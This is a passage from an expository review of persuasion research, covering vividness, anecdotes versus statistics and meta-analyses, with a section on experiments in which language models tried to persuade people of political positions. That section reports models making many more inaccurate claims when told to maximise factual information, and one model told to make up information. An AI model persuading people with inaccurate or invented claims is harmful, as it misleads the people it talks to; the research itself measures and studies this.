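Many vividness experiments were small, and small experiments often miss real effects. Sherer and Rogers had 80 participants in total, and Smith and Shaffer's first experiment had 14 or 15 in each group. If vividness improves attitudes by d = 0.31, the positive average that Blondé and Girandola found in 2016, an experiment with 15 readers per group would get a statistically significant result only about one time in eight. With 40 per group, it would do so a little more than one time in four. Researchers would need about 165 readers per group to detect the effect four times out of five.

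Suppose 20 teams each run the experiment with 40 readers per group. On average, five or six will report that vividness works and the rest will find no reliable difference. Someone reading all 20 reports might call the effect elusive, even though it was real and the same size every time. Taylor and Thompson weighed separate results instead of pooling them, so they could have made this mistake.

A null result is evidence against an effect only if the experiment would probably have detected one. The width of the confidence interval shows whether it would have. If two groups of 15 have the same average, the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.75 to 0.75, so a large effect in either direction is still possible. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about −0.09 to 0.09, and anything more than a tiny effect would be unlikely. The failed replication of the Rokia experiment gave a similarly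 narrow interval, but most of the early vividness experiments were too small to give one.

Weak manipulations make the problem worse. If the pallid message is already fairly lively, the two versions may differ too little to produce different attitudes. Most of the early studies had no manipulation checks, so nobody can tell which null results have this cause. But a defender of vividness can take this objection too far. Smith and Shaffer point out that even after a successful check, someone can still say the manipulation was too weak to change attitudes. Explaining away every null result like this would mean that none could count as evidence against the effect.

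The experiments in which vividness backfired are better evidence against a general effect than all the null results of the early studies, because weak manipulations and small samples don't explain them well. As Smith and Shaffer argue, a weak manipulation should bring the difference between messages closer to zero, not reverse it. If the true effect were d = 0.31 in every setting, an experiment with 40 readers per group would produce a significant result in the wrong direction less than once in a thousand attempts. Several such results have appeared in a few dozen experiments, so the true effect of vividness is very probably negative in some settings.

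## When vivid information does persuade

Taylor and Thompson weighed the early experiments one at a time. Blondé and Girandola pooled the results of 43 randomised experiments from 27 articles, all they could find by March 2015. Vivid messages had an average advantage of d = 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions, so vividness does seem to help a little. Almost four in five of the effects on attitudes were positive, although fewer than half were statistically significant on their own.

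Blondé and Girandola report a total sample of 7,575 people, but that figure counts people twice if they answered questions on both attitudes and intentions. The samples in their table add up to 5,188.

### How far to trust the average

A few extreme results account for much of the effect. Without these outliers, the average falls to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions, little more than half the original size in each case. Both averages remain statistically significant, and Blondé and Girandola describe their findings as unchanged.

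Missing results may also have raised the average. Blondé and Girandola found 57 eligible articles but dropped 30 because they couldn't get the full text or the article lacked the necessary numbers. If the missing articles had an average effect of zero and counted as much as the others, the average for attitudes would be about 0.15. The lopsided funnel plots are another reason to suspect the published average is too high.

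The ten attitude experiments with at least 160 participants average about 0.25 with simple weights, or 0.20 without the most extreme of them. Bias towards striking results in small studies can't easily explain these averages. A true average of around 0.2 seems a reasonable guess, at least for the people in these experiments. About four in five of the experiments used students, and about as many took place in the United States.

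Blondé and Girandola found larger effects on intentions among older participants, but the finding depends on a single experiment. Only six of the experiments on intentions reported an average age. It was between 18 and 21 in five of them and 38 in the sixth, by De Wit, Das and Vet (2008). That experiment also had the largest effect in the whole pool (d = 2.22), so age and effect size appear to rise together.

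De Wit and colleagues compared a personal testimonial with statistics, so their result is evidence about stories versus statistics. The most relevant results on whether vividness itself helps are the 11 on attitudes that compare abstract information with concrete or easily pictured information. These also average about 0.2 with simple weights.

### Favourable and unfavourable thoughts

An average effect of 0.2 could hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Kisielius and Sternthal's theory predicts both, because it holds that the effect of vividness depends on which thoughts come to mind. *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*, the dissertation mentioned earlier, explains the reasoning. A vivid message contains many cues, so people connect it with more of what they already know. This gives them more ways to retrieve relevant information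 when they form a judgment.

Vividness would then amplify a reader's reaction, whether favourable or unfavourable. Suppose a plain car advertisement brings three thoughts to mind and a vivid one brings six. If two-thirds of a reader's thoughts are favourable, the plain version leaves her with one more favourable thought than unfavourable, and the vivid version with two more. If her thoughts are mostly unfavourable, the vivid version instead doubles the surplus of unfavourable thoughts.

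The article that tested the theory, *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, contributed three results to the meta-analysis, all comparing words with pictures. Blondé and Girandola calculate the effects as −0.28, −0.46 and +0.16. The mixed signs fit the theory, but each result came from 58 to 90 people, and none differs reliably from zero. Another weakness is that the theory can explain any result afterwards, since a researcher can always suppose that the right thoughts came to mind. To test it properly, the researcher has to predict those thoughts in advance or control them.

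One way to make such a prediction is to look at the audience's existing preferences. Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011), in *Who Believes the Hype?*, kept the tone of company information constant and varied only how vivid the language was. Vivid language swayed investors mainly when the information went against their position. The amplifier idea does not easily explain this, since unwelcome news should bring more objections to mind. Perhaps investors accept welcome news even when it is worded dully, so vivid language adds little.

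### Vividness that distracts

Frey and Eagly expected vivid messages to do best when people were free to ignore them. They played students recorded messages on social issues, one of which argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. Some students heard a message seemingly by accident, while others were told to pay attention. In the first group, the vivid version was less persuasive and less memorable than the pallid one. In the second, vividness affected neither persuasion nor memory. According to Smith and Shaffer, vividness was again a disadvantage in a second experiment, which surprised Frey and Eagly.

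Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language, examples and metaphors had made the main point harder for the students to grasp. Someone who is half listening may notice a striking phrase and miss the argument around it, but someone who is trying to follow can take in both.

Their result of d = −0.46 is the only statistically significant negative result among the 37 attitude results in Blondé and Girandola's table. The evidence that vividness can backfire therefore comes largely from one pair of researchers. But other attempts to show that vivid messages persuade more when attention is divided have failed too. In studies by Taylor and Wood, described in the same dissertation, people heard vivid or plain radio messages with full or divided attention, and the vivid ones had no special advantage when attention was divided.

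### Fit between the details and the argument

Smith and Shaffer offer another explanation of Frey and Eagly's result. The pallid message about airlines argued that publicity would give terrorists what they wanted. In the vivid version, the terrorists became "these foaming martyrs". A listener who pictures such a person might well want a warning before boarding, the opposite of what the message recommends. On this view, vividness makes a message more persuasive when the images support the argument and can weaken it otherwise.

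Their own first experiment used the health messages described earlier. The "bone-crushing accidents" fitted the claim that alcohol is dangerous, while the snail had little to do with it. Students who read the fitting version later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for those who read either the snail version or the pallid one. In a pretest, people mostly produced neutral images for the snail version, so it was more irrelevant to the argument than contrary to it.

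The second experiment returned to the airline message and measured the attitudes of 288 students. Smith and Shaffer kept close to Frey and Eagly's vivid wording for the version with poor fit. For the version with good fit, they wrote about pranksters making hoax calls, which makes public warnings seem pointless. They also wrote strong and weak arguments for each version, including a weak one that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who think about a message should be more impressed by strong arguments than by weak ones, so the gap in attitudes between the two shows how closely they considered it. The table gives the average attitude on a nine-point scale.

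| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallid | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, good fit | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Vivid, poor fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

The gap was reliably larger for the version with good fit than for the one with poor fit, but in the full sample neither differed reliably from the pallid version. Both differed reliably from it among students who said they don't much enjoy effortful thinking. For these students, strong arguments had no clear advantage over weak ones when the fit was poor. Vividness made no clear difference to how students who enjoy thinking responded to the arguments. However, the difference between the two groups' responses did not reach statistical significance, so this part of the result is tentative.

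A fitting image also did less for weak arguments than for strong ones, raising attitudes by 0.23 of a point compared with 0.74. Smith and Shaffer therefore advise communicators to test their arguments without imagery first, then check what people picture when they read the vivid version.

Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin made a related distinction in *Figural vividness and persuasion* (2011). As Blondé and Girandola explain it, "figural" vividness applies to the main points of a message and should help, while "ground" vividness applies to side details and should distract. In the story of Martin's stroke, the knife slipping out of his hand is figural because it shows what a stroke does. A detailed description of the kitchen curtains would be ground. The effect that Blondé and Girandola took from this work was positive but unreliable (d = 0.24, 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7).

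Two experiments from the earlier sections don't fit this rule. Vivid details such as the guacamole on the carpet and the Darth Vader toothbrush influenced judgments even though they were irrelevant to the decision. Participants in both studies knew they had to weigh evidence and reach a decision. Frey and Eagly found that vividness made a message less persuasive only when people weren't trying to listen, so irrelevant details may distract a casual audience but not a jury. This is only a guess, because no experiment described here varied both attention and relevance.

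### Instructions to elaborate

In a 1989 experiment, McGill and Anand told half of their participants to elaborate on the vivid information, and vividness had an effect only in that half. Blondé and Girandola suggest that this is because information is easier to retrieve after people have thought about it, and because thinking about vivid information produces more mental images. The effect was very large (d = 1.35), but the experiment had only 30 participants, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.1.

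Paying attention to a message evidently isn't enough to produce this benefit, because vividness didn't make the message more persuasive to Frey and Eagly's attentive listeners. McGill and Anand asked people to do more than pay attention, and few readers of a leaflet or an advertisement will do that unprompted.

Some people may need less prompting to form mental pictures. In *Print advertising*, Fennis, Das and Fransen found that vivid advertisements for a functional product improved attitudes only among people who form strong mental pictures. Vivid advertisements for an experiential product worked whether or not people had this ability, probably because they made almost everyone picture something. The finding for functional products conflicts with the four studies by Pham and colleagues, in which people who form strong mental pictures often relied less on vivid information than others did.

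### What the pooled results say about these theories

Blondé and Girandola ran a meta-regression for each of these conditions, which tests whether studies with more of some feature tend to report larger effects. The table shows how many results each test included and whether it found a reliable link with the size of the vividness effect.

| Feature of the study | Attitudes: results | Attitudes: reliable link? | Intentions: results | Intentions: reliable link? |
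|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher recall of the message | 8 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| More thoughts of any kind | 9 | No | 9 | No |
| More favourable thoughts | 6 | Yes | 7 | No |
| More unfavourable thoughts | 5 | No | 6 | No |
| Vivid details fit the argument | 31 | No | 22 | No |
| Positive topic | 26 | Yes | 20 | No |

This is weak evidence for Nisbett and Ross on memory and Kisielius and Sternthal on favourable thoughts, and against Smith and Shaffer on fit. Most of the tests used very few results, and they compare whole studies, not people within a study. Participants will recall more from a message with twelve facts than from one with four, but the two messages will also differ in many other ways. Shedler and Manis looked at individual participants and found that memory did not account for the effect of vividness.

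The test of favourable thoughts had only six results for attitudes, and none came from Kisielius and Sternthal's own experiments. The result for positive topics is based on more results, 26, and Blondé and Girandola take it as support for the same theory. But all 11 of the positive topics were commercial and none of the 15 negative ones was, so the finding might mean only that vividness works better in advertisements than in health warnings. Besides, an unpleasant topic can produce thoughts that favour the message. A photograph of a diseased lung might persuade someone to stop smoking because it is horrible to look at.

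The test of fit used more results than any other in the table, but it is also inconclusive. When an experiment had several versions, Blondé and Girandola compared only the least vivid with the most vivid. Their figure for Smith and Shaffer's second experiment, d = 0.30, matches the comparison between the pallid version and the vivid one with good fit. The same calculation for the vivid version with poor fit gives about −0.02. They therefore seem to have counted an experiment designed to vary fit only as an example of good fit. Across all 31 results, the 95% interval for the effect of fit runs from −0.21 to 0.39, so Blondé and Girandola did not detect an effect, but they also did not rule out one as large as the difference of 0.32 between Smith and Shaffer's two vivid versions.

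### Stories about the reader's own life

All the messages so far were the same for every reader. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories about each participant's own life. Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. A language model then wrote the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupts their life, and they spent six or seven minutes continuing it. Whenever they paused, the software suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore.

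In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait for a medical appointment, caused by government cuts to grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the personalised stories with an expert-written story on the same issue, and with stories co-written in the same way on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured attitudes towards policy and psychological closeness, which is how near and relevant a problem feels. The table shows the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

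| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

A problem can evidently come to feel much closer without people wanting to do more about it. The stories raised closeness by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but their effect on attitudes ranged from almost nothing to substantial. By subtraction, the expert stories increased closeness by 0.44 and 0.52 compared with unrelated writing, but changed attitudes by only −0.06 and 0.13.

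Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Consistent with this, the stories changed attitudes to science funding among people who knew little about it (by 0.32 against the expert story and 0.21 against unrelated writing), but hardly at all among the rest. But the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The first asked only two questions, one of which was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about a delayed appointment gives readers no reason to answer that more favourably. The second asked seven questions about the importance of satellite security, spending on it, and voting.

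The results for closeness are less impressive than they look because the questions so closely matched the task. People spent six minutes writing about how cuts to science funding could affect them, and then immediately rated how clearly they could imagine such effects. Unsurprisingly, they scored higher than people who had written about a celebrity.

Participants' comments suggest that vivid details could also hinder persuasion. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme both among things people thought had worked and among things they thought had not, because some found it easy to picture and others found it unbelievable. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the first experiment came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. This resembles the distraction that Frey and Eagly described, except that here the story itself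 distracted people.

The experiments can't show how much of the change in attitudes came from vividness or personal relevance, because no group received the same facts in a plain, impersonal form. Some of the change may have come from the facts themselves. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the substantive positive comments were about discovering a hidden dependence or vulnerability, for instance that card payments rely on satellites. People who learn this for the first time have a new reason to support satellite security, which they could also have got from a dull paragraph.

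## The case for statistics, and direct comparisons with anecdotes

Statistics can persuade people, even in a dull paragraph, by giving them a good reason to believe something. A figure about many cases is usually a better reason than a story about one case, so statistics should persuade readers more if they notice the difference.

### Why the figure is better evidence

Suppose one drug helps 70% of patients and another helps 50%. Someone who hears from one randomly chosen user of each drug has a 35% chance of hearing that the better drug worked and the worse one didn't, and a 15% chance of hearing the opposite. Half the time, both drugs will have worked or both will have failed, and the stories won't help her choose. If she instead sees results from 200 patients on each drug, the chance that the worse drug comes out ahead is less than one in ten thousand.

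Real anecdotes are less informative than this, because the people who tell them rarely pick them at random. If 1,000 people take the worse drug, about 500 of them can truthfully say that it helped, and the manufacturer can put any of them in an advertisement. *Involved but Inaccurate* (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) points out that an isolated anecdote can support any position, and cites models of rational choice in which people ignore an anecdote that contradicts good statistics. Persuaders can choose misleading figures too, for instance by starting a trend in a convenient year. But readers can ask how many people a figure covers and over what period, whereas an anecdote is still a single case however much they ask about it.

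The elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory of persuasion, gives a reason to think that people will often find statistics more convincing than anecdotes, as they should. It holds that people examine arguments closely when they care about an issue and are able to think about it, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as an attractive speaker. People who examine the arguments should notice that a large sample is stronger evidence than one case. However, statistics may also meet more resistance. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus cite studies in which people thought of more objections to statistics than to anecdotes.

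### Experiments that favour statistics

In *Anecdotal, statistical, and causal evidence*, Hoeken (2001) gave 324 people a newspaper article claiming that a new cultural centre would be profitable. Different versions supported the claim with a single case, with figures about many cases, or with an explanation of why the centre would make money. The figures convinced readers more than either the case or the explanation did.

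Statistics suited this topic because the claim was a financial forecast, nobody in the article was ill or in danger, and a reader's obvious question was how such centres usually perform.

A 2005 review by the communication researcher Jos Hornikx covered the same three kinds of evidence and added expert evidence, meaning an expert's confirmation of a claim. According to *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of normatively strong and normatively weak expert evidence* (2006), Hornikx concluded that statistical and causal evidence are more persuasive than anecdotes. He found too few studies of expert evidence to rank it. The review did not pool effect sizes, so it can't show how much more persuasive statistics are than anecdotes.

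The ranking may not hold everywhere, even within Western Europe. In Hornikx and Hoeken's experiment with 600 people (*Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*), the relative persuasiveness of the four kinds of evidence differed between France and the Netherlands.

Allen and Preiss (1997), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of narrative and statistical evidence using meta-analysis*, pooled 15 investigations and found that statistics were more persuasive than stories, with an average effect of r = 0.101 (a d of about 0.20). This counts against the idea that people generally neglect numbers when they could have a story. But the effect is small enough that stories could easily have been more persuasive in several of the investigations.

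### When emotions run high

A later and larger meta-analysis suggests that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more depends on the issue. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuaded more when emotional engagement was high, that is, when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health, or affected the reader personally. Statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or it affected other people.

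A health charity and a consumer magazine could therefore both be right about what works for their own readers. But the three features tend to occur together. A leaflet about cancer describes a severe threat, concerns health and often addresses the reader's own risk, so comparing studies can't easily show which feature matters. Cancer leaflets and articles about cultural centres also differ in many other ways, such as who wrote them and how familiar the facts are.

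In *UTA study*, a university press release about the meta-analysis, Booth (2020) writes that people rely more on anecdotes than on facts when they feel anxious and vulnerable. This claim is about individuals' feelings, whereas severity, health and personal relevance are properties of the issue, and people can read about a severe threat calmly.

The better evidence on feelings comes from experiments that manipulated them. In the first of four studies in a 2014 paper, Freling and colleagues asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a co-worker's experience favoured the other. The researchers made some participants more involved in the decision by making them feel more vulnerable, and made others more involved without doing so. Involvement without added vulnerability reduced reliance on the co-worker's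 story, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, but involvement with added vulnerability increased it.

Freling and colleagues consider this a bias because risk shouldn't change which option is better. A drug that works better than its rival still works better for someone who is very likely to catch the disease, and that person has more to lose by choosing wrongly. Their second study reproduced the result with a different choice and traced it to emotional engagement. The other two studies found that vulnerability influenced holistic thinkers, who pay more attention to context, more than analytic thinkers, who tend to consider an object separately from its surroundings.

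The cause may be narrower than "emotional engagement". The Institute for Public Relations summarises related experiments in which anxiety made people more likely to choose the option with the better anecdote, while sadness did not. If anxiety is the cause, the finding applies better to a leaflet about the reader's own risk of a stroke than to an appeal for a hungry child, which is more likely to cause pity.

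These experiments also gave people a different task from most of the studies in the meta-analyses. Participants had to choose between two options when the ratings conflicted with the colleague's story. Someone who reads a leaflet usually sees evidence for only one conclusion. The experiments show which evidence people follow when the two kinds conflict, but a story could still be persuasive on its own even if people follow the ratings when they have both.

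### Close and distant issues

Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus use psychological distance to explain much the same pattern. An issue is distant if it concerns other people, a faraway place or the distant future. People tend to think about distant issues in general terms and about close ones in specific terms. Evidence should be more persuasive when it matches the way people are thinking, so figures should work better for distant issues and individual cases for close ones.

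In their experiments, statistics became more persuasive relative to anecdotes as distance increased. Distance also affected how personally useful people found each kind of evidence. In a separate test, statistics worked relatively better on people who had been thinking about the issue abstractly beforehand, and anecdotes on people who had been thinking about it concretely. Because these experiments manipulated distance or ways of thinking directly, they avoid the main weakness of comparing cancer leaflets from one study with business articles from another.

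Their prediction is only about relative advantage. Suppose a charity writes one appeal for hungry families at home and another for hungry families abroad. Both may feel distant to a comfortable donor, so statistics might persuade better in both appeals, but by a smaller margin at home. A researcher who tested only the appeal for families at home would then report that statistics work better, while one who studied an issue close to the readers' own lives might report the opposite. This could explain some of the contradictory results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can say in advance at what distance the advantage should switch from anecdotes to statistics.

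Two earlier tests gave the theory less support. Kim and Nan (2019) predicted that anecdotes would be more persuasive than statistics in the close situation and less persuasive in the distant one. They found that distance made a difference, but they did not find this full reversal. Ma and Nan (2018) asked non-smoking students to imagine that either their best friend or an average student smoked, and then asked whether they would try to persuade that person to stop. They found no differences in intentions. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus object that 69% of the participants had no close friend who smoked, so imagining one may not have made the issue feel close, and that the non-narrative message was too concrete to count as statistical. Both objections are reasonable, but they came after the result was known.

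### An average close to zero

The largest set of direct comparisons found almost no overall difference between stories and statistics. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) pooled 65 comparisons from 50 studies with 13,113 participants. The average effect was r = 0.016 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.045), or a d of about 0.03. With an effect that small, a random reader of one kind of message would score above a random reader of the other about 51% of the time. Neither kind had a reliable advantage in health messages as a whole or in messages on other topics.

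An average like this could mean that stories and statistics are nearly always equally persuasive, or that each is more persuasive in different settings. Suppose that stories are more persuasive by r = 0.10 in 33 comparisons, and statistics are more persuasive by the same amount in the other 32. The average then favours stories by only 0.0015, although the kind of evidence matters in every comparison, and by about as much as Allen and Preiss found. A vaccination campaign that looked only at the average would conclude that it could choose between the two kinds of leaflet at random, and it would choose the weaker one half of the time.

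The width of Xu's interval suggests that the true effects differ. It extends about 0.030 on either side of the average, whereas a pool of this size would have given about 0.017 if all 65 comparisons had estimated the same effect. If the comparisons had all been the same size, the extra width would imply that most true effects lie between roughly −0.18 and 0.21. The real spread is probably somewhat smaller, because the comparisons had anywhere from 20 to 1,270 participants, but differences in both directions could still be large enough to matter to a campaign.

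Xu also looked for settings in which one kind of evidence works better. Stories had a reliable advantage in health messages that recommended prevention, such as vaccination or sunscreen. They also did better in health messages when the participants weren't students. Because researchers test so many messages on students, the experiments may understate how well stories persuade the patients and parents whom health campaigns want to reach.

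Results like these need some caution because they come from dividing one pool of studies in several ways. If a reviewer tests ten possible moderators and none has a real effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant. The advantage for prevention is plausible, but it doesn't obviously follow from the explanation based on strong emotions, because a message that asks people to be screened for cancer is probably more frightening than one that recommends sunscreen.

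### Whether the meta-analyses conflict

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Overall result | Result for particular settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss | 15 investigations | r = 0.101 in favour of statistics | |
| Freling and colleagues | 61 papers | Depends on emotional engagement | Anecdotes win for severe threats, health and issues affecting oneself; statistics win for mild threats, other topics and issues affecting others |
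| Xu | 65 comparisons from 50 studies | r = 0.016, not significant | Stories win for health messages on prevention, and for health messages outside student samples |

The averages in the first and last rows may differ by less than they seem to. The 0.101 average comes from only 15 investigations, so it depends a lot on which topics researchers happened to choose. If each investigation had about 150 participants and the true effects varied as much as the rough calculation above allows, the 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.17. If a positive sign in Xu's result also means an advantage for statistics, this interval would just touch the upper end of Xu's.

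About four in five studies in the later meta-analysis appeared after 1997, so the two meta-analyses cover largely different experiments. Researchers have tested many more health messages since then. If stories do better on health, the average should have moved in their favour even if readers haven't changed.

The disagreement over health is harder to explain. Freling and colleagues found that anecdotes are more persuasive on health issues and statistics on others, whereas Xu found no reliable difference between the two on either kind of issue. Both can't be right about the same messages, but they may have selected different studies or defined anecdotes differently. Such decisions can matter a great deal. For example, the pool of 65 comparisons includes an experiment by De Wit, Das and Vet in which the personal testimonial did exceptionally well, and which Blondé and Girandola counted as a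 test of vividness.

They may also have combined outcomes differently. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis that separated outcomes, found that statistics had more effect than stories on beliefs and attitudes, but less on intentions. A meta-analysis with more studies of intentions would therefore tend to favour stories.

Environmental messages don't fit a simple division between health and everything else. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a meta-analysis, found that narratives increased people's perception of risk and their intention to act. The effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the conditions, and was stronger when the statistics were about the local area. That doesn't fit well with the theory of distance, which predicts that individual cases should have the advantage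 on close issues such as local ones. But local figures may simply be more useful to readers than national ones.

Together, the meta-analyses give little reason to expect either anecdotes or statistics to be more persuasive on a new topic. Threat is the best-supported moderator, because experiments that manipulated vulnerability and anxiety also found that anecdotes do better when people feel threatened.

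### Facts and stories in conversations with AI

The largest recent comparison of factual argument with storytelling is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, one of 19 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

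Each model received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction told it only to be as persuasive as possible. With that instruction, attitudes moved 8.3 points further towards the position than in the control group. The table shows how much larger or smaller the effect was with each of the other instructions.

| Instruction | What the model was to do | Difference from the basic instruction, in points |
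|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the participant's own moral values | −0.78 |
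| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Information therefore beat storytelling by about 2.3 points, and the result was fairly consistent across the four sets of conversations. Information had a reliable advantage over the basic instruction in each set, between 1.4 and 2.8 points, while the effect of storytelling ranged from −0.8 to +0.8 points and never differed reliably from zero.

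Storytelling moved attitudes by about 8 points compared with no persuasive conversation, but the models were no more persuasive when telling stories than when they could argue as they liked. They may have been poor storytellers. A language model has no personal experiences, so it has to invent them or borrow someone else's, and the consent form had told participants that they might be talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point, and stress that their results don't show that storytelling is less effective in general. A person describing her own eviction might do much better in a conversation about housing policy.

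Facts may also work well on political issues. Many of these concern taxes, transport or other people's lives, the kinds of issues on which Freling and colleagues found that statistics had an advantage.

The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The more persuasive models did worse when they had the instruction to use information:

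| Model | Accurate claims with the information instruction | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of claims also rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 with other instructions. At the rates in the table, a typical conversation would contain nine or ten inaccurate claims with the information instruction, compared with about two with the others.

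The accuracy scores came from another AI model that could search the web. Hackenburg and colleagues compared its ratings with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages and found a correlation of 0.84. That is good enough to compare averages, although the model will have misjudged some individual claims.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one version of the second experiment, the researchers told a model to make up information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate was only 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary information instruction, and the model was no more persuasive. Because the increase was so small, this was a weak test of whether falsehoods help.

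### Why many facts are not the same as statistics

Hackenburg and colleagues measured "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Statistics are only one kind of checkable claim, so these experiments don't show that statistics persuade better than anecdotes.

Suppose that a model argues for free bus travel for teenagers. It might cite a statistic, such as that 12% of 4,000 teenagers in a survey had missed a class because of the fare. It might also say that the council raised fares twice last year and that a neighbouring city already has such a scheme. Finally, it might give an anecdote about a 16-year-old, named in the local newspaper, who gave up her Saturday job because she couldn't afford the bus. Each of these four claims adds one to the count, so the survey of 4,000 people has the same weight as the anecdote about one person.

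The argument from sample size therefore can't explain why the information instruction worked so well. A message with 25 minor facts has a much higher information density than a message with one statistic, even if that statistic is excellent. The models may have persuaded people by telling them relevant things they didn't know, which fits with participants reporting that they learned more from the denser conversations. But people sometimes assume that a position is right because it has many arguments in its favour. Freling and colleagues mention this as a shortcut that people take when they aren't thinking carefully, so being persuaded this way doesn't mean recognising good evidence.

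The number of claims may not be the main cause. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99), so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. Random assignment shows that the information instruction made the models more persuasive, but it probably changed their tone and apparent confidence as well as the number of facts. Deep canvassing, the least successful strategy, required the model to spend part of the conversation asking questions, which left less time for arguments of any kind.

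To compare statistics with anecdotes, a researcher would have to keep the number of claims the same and change only what they were about. For example, one model's message could contain ten claims about large groups of bus passengers, and another model's message could contain ten about a single passenger.

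## The case that statistics change beliefs and stories change intentions

Statistics may be better at changing beliefs, and stories at changing intentions. For example, a statistic about strokes might convince more readers that high blood pressure is dangerous, while Martin's story might get more of them to plan a visit to the pharmacy.

In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, the meta-analysis of health messages mentioned earlier, the communication researcher Simon Zebregs and colleagues reported that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than narratives did, while narratives had more influence on intentions. They therefore advise health campaigners to choose the type of evidence that suits their main aim. On this advice, a leaflet that corrects a false belief about a vaccine should use figures, while one for people who trust the vaccine but haven't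 booked an appointment should tell a story.

The pool had only 15 comparisons, some of which Allen and Preiss had also used. Unless every study measured all three outcomes, each result comes from fewer than 15, so one or two unusual experiments could have changed it.

### Reasoning and feeling

Zebregs and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that statistics, beliefs and attitudes all have to do mainly with reasoning, while narratives and intentions have more to do with feeling. A figure about many cases is a good reason to believe a claim, but acting on the claim also takes motivation, which fear or sympathy can supply. Martin's story adds little to the evidence that high blood pressure causes strokes, but it may frighten a reader into having her own blood pressure checked.

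Sherer and Rogers found that emotional material changed intentions while concrete material affected beliefs, which fits this account quite well. But their experiment was small, and it varied the components of vividness rather than comparing stories with statistics.

The weakest part of the account is its treatment of attitudes. People often evaluate things by how they feel about them. A man who dreads needles may have a poor opinion of vaccination even though he accepts every figure about its benefits. The account has to group attitudes with reasoning because statistics affected them more, but it could have grouped them with feeling if stories had affected them more. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) found that narratives had larger effects than non-narrative messages on attitudes as well as intentions, although many non-narrative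 messages contain no statistics.

The account would be more convincing if it correctly predicted differences within a single type of outcome. Deciding to move savings for a higher interest rate is an intention, but it hardly involves feeling, so statistics should work better there. An attitude towards refugees is often emotional, so stories should work better there. If either statistics or stories worked better in both cases, the division between reasoning and feeling would be the wrong explanation.

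### Whether the outcome makes the difference

Zebregs and colleagues analysed each outcome separately, so the results for beliefs and intentions may come from different experiments. If, for example, most of the studies of beliefs were about healthy eating and most of the studies of intentions were about cancer, stories might do better on intentions only because cancer is more threatening, which is the condition that Freling and colleagues identified. Random assignment within each study can't rule this out, because nobody assigned topics to outcomes at random.

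A better test would give some people a statistic, some a story and some neither, then ask all of them what they believe and what they plan to do. If the matching account is right, the statistic should change beliefs more than the story does, and the story should change intentions more than the statistic does.

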